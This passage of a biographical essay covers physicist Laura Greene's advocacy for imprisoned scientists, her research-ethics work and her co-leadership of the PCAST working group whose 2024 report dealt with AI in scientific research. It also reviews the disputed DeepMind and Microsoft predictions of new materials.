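They also pointed out that US and Soviet physicists began visiting one another around 1960, when relations between their countries were far more dangerous. But those visits followed an exchange agreement that the two governments signed in 1958. Greene also overstated the results when she said in her address that US-Soviet collaboration led to the standard theory of superconductivity. That theory appeared before the visits began, although Soviet theorists did much to develop it.

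### Appeals for imprisoned scientists

Greene's human-rights work began in graduate school. In the late 1970s the physicist Kurt Gottfried asked her to mentor Elena Sevilla, a physics student who had spent two years in prison in Argentina. The Argentine government would release Sevilla only if another country accepted her, and the United States did. Greene joined Amnesty International, which had followed the case, and was still a member four decades later.

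As an APS leader, Greene worked with the society's Committee on International Freedom of Scientists, which monitors cases such as that of Omid Kokabee, an Iranian graduate student at the University of Texas at Austin. Iran arrested him in 2011 when he went home to see his family, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. According to Greene, this was because he had refused to do weapons research. In 2014 the APS and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) each gave him an award for scientific freedom. The societies could then tell the Iranian government that more than 100,000 scientists knew about him.

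Iran released Kokabee in 2016. Greene wrote only that "we think" this was a win, and her caution is justified because Kokabee had kidney cancer, and his health may have mattered as much as the letters. She called the appeals "nothing political", since the societies said only that they were worried about him. But the APS award is named for Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet physicist whose government sent him into internal exile for dissent, and Iranian officials almost certainly saw the implied criticism.

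Iran arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian specialist in disaster medicine who worked in Sweden, during a visit in 2016 and sentenced him to death for spying, which he denies. In December 2017 Greene and the president of the AAAS signed a letter to the Iranian government on his behalf, the first that the two societies' presidents had sent jointly. The letter did not free him, and neither did a prisoner exchange in June 2024, when Iran released two Swedish citizens and Sweden released a former Iranian official whom a Swedish court had convicted of war crimes.

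### Is the advocacy political?

All these cases are open to the objection that they are political, because each involves asking a government to change its decision about who may cross a border, who may leave a prison or how much to spend on research.

Greene says people are most effective in this work when they are "non-partisan". This claim is narrower than "beyond the realm of any politics", and much better. A society whose members vote for both parties would lose some of them if it took a side. Blunt, a Republican, might have been slower to criticize a Republican president's budget if the APS had presented its case as opposition to Trump. Similarly, a foreign government can release a sick prisoner more easily if the people asking have not denounced it.

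Greene's own evidence contradicts the wider claim. Even her workshops for women scientists abroad were part of a program partly funded by the US State Department. Political events also led her to realize that science diplomacy had to apply inside the United States as well. In early 2017 she told Gaal that the election had made her realize this, and a year later she dated the realization to the travel ban.

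### Service honors and research ethics

In 2019 the APS gave Greene its Five Sigma Physicist Award, which honors members for science policy advocacy. On her CV, Greene links the award to her frequent visits to Congress and the executive branch between 2015 and 2018, most of which she made with help from the society's government-affairs staff.

In 2024, Greene received the Oersted Medal, which honors lasting contributions to physics education. Earlier winners include Richard Feynman and Carl Sagan. She has taught outside her own university in public lectures, school visits and professional workshops from Indonesia to Ghana.

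Since her presidency she has spent more time on research ethics. She was on the APS ethics committee from 2019 to 2021. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, a federation of national physics communities, made her its vice president for outreach and ethics in 2021 and for ethics and collegiality in 2025. In her CV, published by the National MagLab, she describes herself as a "behind the scenes consultant" to *Nature*, *Science* and the APS, mainly on identifying and managing scientific misconduct.

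Misconduct has been a serious problem in her field. *Nature* retracted two papers in which Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues claimed superconductivity near room temperature, and investigators for the university concluded that Dias had committed misconduct. In July 2024, a few months after that finding became public, Greene published "The US Physics Community is Not Done Working on Trust" in *MIT Technology Review* with fellow scientists Frances Houle, Kate Kirby and Michael Marder, a former chair of the APS Panel on Public Affairs.

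Greene then helped revise *On Being a Scientist*, a guide to responsible research that the National Academies first published in 1989 and last updated in 2009. Many US universities assign it to new graduate students. From November 2025 to September 2026 she served on an eight-member panel that wrote about the research process, including misconduct, honest mistakes, reproducibility and the treatment of data. She was not on the main committee. The panel did not need that committee's approval for its text, according to the National Academies' *On Being a Scientist Panel on Responsible Conduct and Stewardship*.

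The new edition has now appeared, and the Academies announced it on September 17, 2026. *On Being a Scientist in a Disrupted Research Landscape*, by main committee members Luhar, Pentzer and Leshner (2026), presented it as a response to changes in funding, security and technology since 2009.

AI was one reason for the update. The National Academies' *On Being a Scientist* page describes AI and the gene-editing method CRISPR as technologies that "raise new ethical questions for researchers". The guide would offer examples, discussion questions and possible solutions, but no specific recommendations, as Frueh (2025) explained in *An Enduring Guide to Responsible Research Gets an Update*. At a 2025 planning workshop, Suzanne Ortega, a former president of the Council of Graduate Schools, cited AI as an area where researchers had not yet agreed on clear answers. The topics assigned to Greene's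 panel included the ethics of emerging technologies, but the planners also put that topic in a separate module on trust in research, so her panel may not have written the guide's material on AI.

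## Advising the White House on generative AI

President Joe Biden appointed Greene to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on September 22, 2021. Its members are volunteers whom the president picks without a Senate vote. They study a subject, vote on a report at a public meeting and send it to the president. PCAST has no authority over federal agencies, so its recommendations take effect only if the president, Congress or an agency acts on them. Biden's council had 28 members in 2024. Two of them, the chemical engineer Frances Arnold and the geophysicist Maria Zuber, led it with Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar.

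Greene called the appointment "my opportunity to serve my country" in Florida State University's *FSU physicist Greene named to Biden's science council* (2023). The National MagLab lists her years on the council as 2022 to 2025, which leaves out the first few months. She served until the administration ended. Public comments sent to PCAST (2025) mention a meeting scheduled for January 10, ten days before Biden left office. In *Adventures in PCAST and The Dark Energy of Quantum Materials*, the abstract of a talk she gave that March, Greene wrote that she had spent "most of my last 4 years" working on PCAST.

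The full council votes on every report, so Greene shares responsibility for its advice on semiconductors, biomanufacturing, wildfires, extreme weather and patient safety. A 2023 assessment of the government's nanotechnology program was closer to her own field. But she is most closely tied to the AI report, because she co-led the group that prepared it.

### From deepfakes to scientific research

In April 2023 Biden met the council to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI (Associated Press, *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals*, PBS, 2023). On May 13 PCAST announced a working group on generative AI, led by Greene and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. The group asked the public for submissions of up to five pages by August 1 and listed five questions, all about trustworthy information. For example, it asked how people could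 tell whether a recording came from its claimed source, and how to stop AI-generated messages from drowning out voters who write to their representatives.

The group's first subject was disinformation and deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. The post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* repeated this description on LessWrong, a forum whose users often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The poster noted that the inquiry did not seem to be specifically about existential risk, but wondered whether that might come up. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) also responded, warning the group against requiring people to attach proof of origin to their images, because this would suppress lawful pictures by people who lacked the tools or who would be in danger if someone traced them.

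On May 19 the council heard two panels of experts in San Diego, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023). The science panel was mostly optimistic. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and NVIDIA described a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins.

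The panel on society was more worried. The economist Daron Acemoglu feared that AI would automate work without creating new tasks for the people it displaced. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, had sent AI-written letters to 7,200 state legislators to study whether such letters could pass as messages from voters. The minutes leave out the discussions that followed, including any questions from Greene.

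Biden met the council again in San Francisco on September 27 and promised executive action on AI that fall (White House, *Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). The order he signed on October 30 gave PCAST 180 days to report on AI's potential role in research on major societal and global challenges. It assigned other questions, including national security, jobs and the authenticity of images and video, to other parts of the government.

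This took away the working group's first subject. The group had already done some work on it, and the experts it consulted included Hany Farid, who studies how to detect manipulated images, and Andy Parsons, who works on proof of origin at Adobe. The new subject suited a physicist and a mathematician better, but it meant that the report was not about the five questions people had answered in the summer of 2023.

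### The five recommendations

PCAST approved the report unanimously on April 23, 2024, and published it on April 29, according to McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*. Most of PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) describes how AI could help in seven areas of science, from chip design to cosmology. Its recommendations serve three goals, which the group's slides match up as follows:

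| Recommendation | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1. Share basic AI resources widely and fairly | Shared resources |
| 2. Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data | Shared resources |
| 3. Support AI research that joins universities, companies, laboratories and agencies | Empowering scientists |
| 4. Adopt principles of responsible AI use at every stage of research | Responsible use |
| 5. Encourage new ways of working with AI assistance | Empowering scientists |

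The first recommendation was mainly about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers shared computing power, data and models. It was then a small pilot that ran partly on donated resources. PCAST wanted the government to expand it quickly and fund it fully. Researchers apply for time on it much as they do at the MagLab. Andrea Goldsmith, Princeton's dean of engineering, said at the April meeting that the effort of writing proposals could put off the researchers NAIRR was most meant to reach. Tao replied that ready-trained scientific models might eventually help, since using one takes far less computing than training one.

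Four of the working group's ten members worked for NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft and Google Cloud, which all sell computing for AI and could profit from a larger NAIRR. Their involvement is a reason to scrutinize the recommendation, but university researchers had been asking for the same thing.

For federal data, PCAST favored techniques such as differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. The group acknowledged that no technique gives perfect privacy.

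The fourth recommendation would have changed researchers' routines the most. PCAST asked funding agencies to consider requiring a plan from anyone who uses AI in a project. The plan would list risks, such as bias or results that nobody can reproduce, and explain how people would supervise any automated step. Agencies already require similar plans for handling data.

### What Greene said for herself

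At the April 2024 meeting, Tao presented examples of AI in science, and Greene presented the goals and recommendations. Much of her presentation follows the slides almost word for word, so it is evidence of what the group agreed on. Her answers to other council members are a better guide to her own views, but PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), only paraphrase those answers.

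Arnold asked how open AI resources could also be secure. Greene, who had just recommended sharing such resources widely, replied that this still had to be worked out and that the NAIRR pilot specifically addressed it. William Dally of NVIDIA suggested cryptographic signatures, which let users check that nobody has altered a model but don't prevent anyone from misusing it.

Greene also thought AI might help with irreproducible research by checking the original data for signs of problems. The physicists Jorge Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel had recently done this by hand, finding suspicious patterns in the magnetic data behind one of Ranga Dias's superconductivity claims. Software could check far more papers, but someone would still have to investigate any strange patterns because they can have innocent causes.

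When Lisa Cooper, a health-equity researcher at Johns Hopkins, asked about the challenges of using AI to shape public policy, Greene mentioned the need to make data anonymous.

After Tao said that software can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, Arnold asked what the equivalent would be in materials science. Greene said humans must be involved at every step of discovery. She had been considering whether someone could interview researchers with a record of successful hunches about new superconductors, then use AI to search the literature for candidates. She added that nobody in her field, correlated electron materials, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials.

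Her interview idea resembles a project the report cites, *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell, whom the working group consulted, and her colleagues had an expert label 879 compounds using a chemist's intuition. They trained a model to find which measurable properties explained the labels. The model recovered a rule the expert already used and found others. They were studying topological semimetals, a different class of quantum material, but the method could in principle work for superconductors.

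### DeepMind's materials predictions

Greene was referring to work that Amil Merchant, Ekin Dogus Cubuk and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in November 2023. Their system, GNoME, looked for crystals that would be stable:

1. It generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy.
3. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the most promising ones.
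4. The network trained on the results, and the cycle started again.

A compound is stable, in this sense, if it cannot lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. The test is the sign of

ΔE = E(compound) − E(best mixture of competing compounds)

at absolute zero. If ΔE is zero or negative, the compound counts as stable. The team found 2.2 million structures that passed against previously known compounds. About 381,000 still passed once the new structures had also competed against one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the method works for its stated purpose.

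In April 2024, about two weeks before Greene spoke, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that the list contained little that was at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", since nobody had shown that they had any function.

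A companion paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had reported that a robotic laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reexamined the data and concluded that the robotic laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases it had made a known compound in which two elements share sites at random, while the predicted compound had a separate site for each element.

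Physicists in Greene's field have particular reasons for doubt. A stable crystal does not necessarily superconduct, and the quantum calculations that GNoME relied on are least reliable where electrons interact strongly. A list of perfectly ordered crystals can also miss important materials. It could include the cuprate lanthanum copper oxide, but not the version with randomly placed strontium atoms, which is the one that superconducts.

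Her remark fit poorly with the report she had just presented, in which the group cited DeepMind's paper as an early success. Tao's first example at the meeting was that AI had predicted millions of stable materials that a laboratory could make automatically. The critics had already disputed both parts of that claim. Still, the minutes record only Greene's assessment of opinion in one field, not a verdict on AI in materials science.

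The report's pages on superconductors contain some errors. PCAST wrote that all practical superconductors need liquid helium and temperatures of −298 °F or less. But −298 °F is about 90 kelvin, which liquid nitrogen can reach. PCAST also wrote that researchers had never been able to design a superconductor predictively. This is fair for the unconventional superconductors Greene studies. However, in 2017 theorists predicted that a lanthanum hydride, a material covered by the standard theory, would superconduct near room temperature under enormous pressure, and experimenters soon confirmed it at about 250 kelvin.

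### How the views on automation have held up

When Greene spoke, AI had already helped researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory find a superconductor made of zirconium, indium and nickel. They found it three months after they began collecting data, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Johns Hopkins APL Discovers New Superconductor Using Human-AI Teaming Approach*. Elizabeth Pogue and colleagues published the work in 2023, and the PCAST report cites it. People made and tested the candidate materials and fed the results back to the model, which is close to what Greene recommended.

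In 2025, Jason Gibson, Richard Hennig and colleagues at the University of Florida carried out a larger search. They trained a neural network to predict how strongly lattice vibrations bind electrons, and used it to narrow more than 1.3 million candidate structures to 741 stable compounds with predicted critical temperatures above 5 kelvin. They then made two that nobody had reported before and confirmed that both superconduct. This advance shows that AI can predict new superconductors. But the method applies only to materials in which lattice vibrations pair the electrons, so the result does not contradict what Greene said about correlated materials.

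Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in January 2025, proposes crystals meant to have a requested property. The team asked for a certain stiffness, made one of the suggested crystals, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured a stiffness within 20 percent of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the oxide was a disordered compound known since 1972 and already in the training data. If so, Palgrave and Schoop's objection applied to the newer system too.

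Researchers are still trying to use AI to find better superconductors. Cubuk left DeepMind and in 2025 co-founded Periodic Labs, which is building laboratories where AI systems can run experiments. One of its goals is to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. A team at Tulane University is trying to show that AI can speed up the same search, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search for Higher Temperature Superconductors*. Cubuk's move from predicting crystals to testing them fits Tao's comment, right after Greene's, that laboratory tests ultimately settle questions about materials.

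PCAST expected AI-assisted science to often be better than either unassisted or fully automated science in the near and medium term. It described the AI tools of 2024 as quite weak at creativity and high-level strategy, and far too unreliable to run without human oversight.

The judgment about creativity now looks outdated in mathematics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, sometimes with little human guidance, and proof-checking software has confirmed many of the results. Tao had recommended pairing AI with this kind of software. People have less need to supervise each step when a computer can check the answer.

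Materials scientists have no such shortcut, because they must make a sample, work out what they have made and measure it. The dispute over the Berkeley robot was about working out what it had made. So Greene's insistence on human involvement has held up better in her own field than the group's general claim has across science, though automated laboratories may weaken it too. PCAST also wrote that human scientists *should* continue to direct research, which is a judgment about what science is for that better AI does not refute.

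### Loss of control, extinction and regulation

Greene has made no known public statement about humans losing control of AI, AI causing human extinction, or how governments should regulate AI companies. The working group's report is weak evidence of her own views on these questions, because 28 people approved it and its subject was scientific research. Its executive summary lists risks such as wrong results, bias, energy use and malicious use, but not loss of control. The group supported "appropriate" regulation and closer monitoring of some dangerous research, such as experiments that make pathogens more harmful.

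### What became of the advice

On May 6, 2024, Biden's White House celebrated the report's publication and NAIRR's first release of computing resources to researchers, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024).

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025. PCAST had already finished its report, so the revocation did not affect it. But the recommendation on responsible use lost much of its support, because PCAST wanted researchers' plans to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden policy document that the new administration did not adopt.

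NAIRR survived under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported it. The National Science Foundation then invited bids to run a permanent operations center, offering up to $35 million over five years. The task force that designed NAIRR had estimated that the full program would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The figures are not quite comparable, because the center would coordinate computing that others supply, but the government was still far from providing the full funding PCAST wanted.

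In November 2025 Trump also ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which connects federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models and brings in companies and universities. The mission overlaps with PCAST's recommendations on data and collaboration. It also includes robotic laboratories and emphasizes automation more than Greene's group did.

Trump named the first 13 members of his own PCAST in March 2026, almost all of them current or former chief executives of large technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The members included Lisa Su of AMD, who had served in Greene's working group, and the physicist John Martinis. In a *Nature* article that *Scientific American* republished, the biologist Vaughan Cooper complained that the council had no biologists and only one university researcher. Greene, in keeping with her non-partisan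 approach, praised Martinis and Su as "outstanding, both in science and technology".
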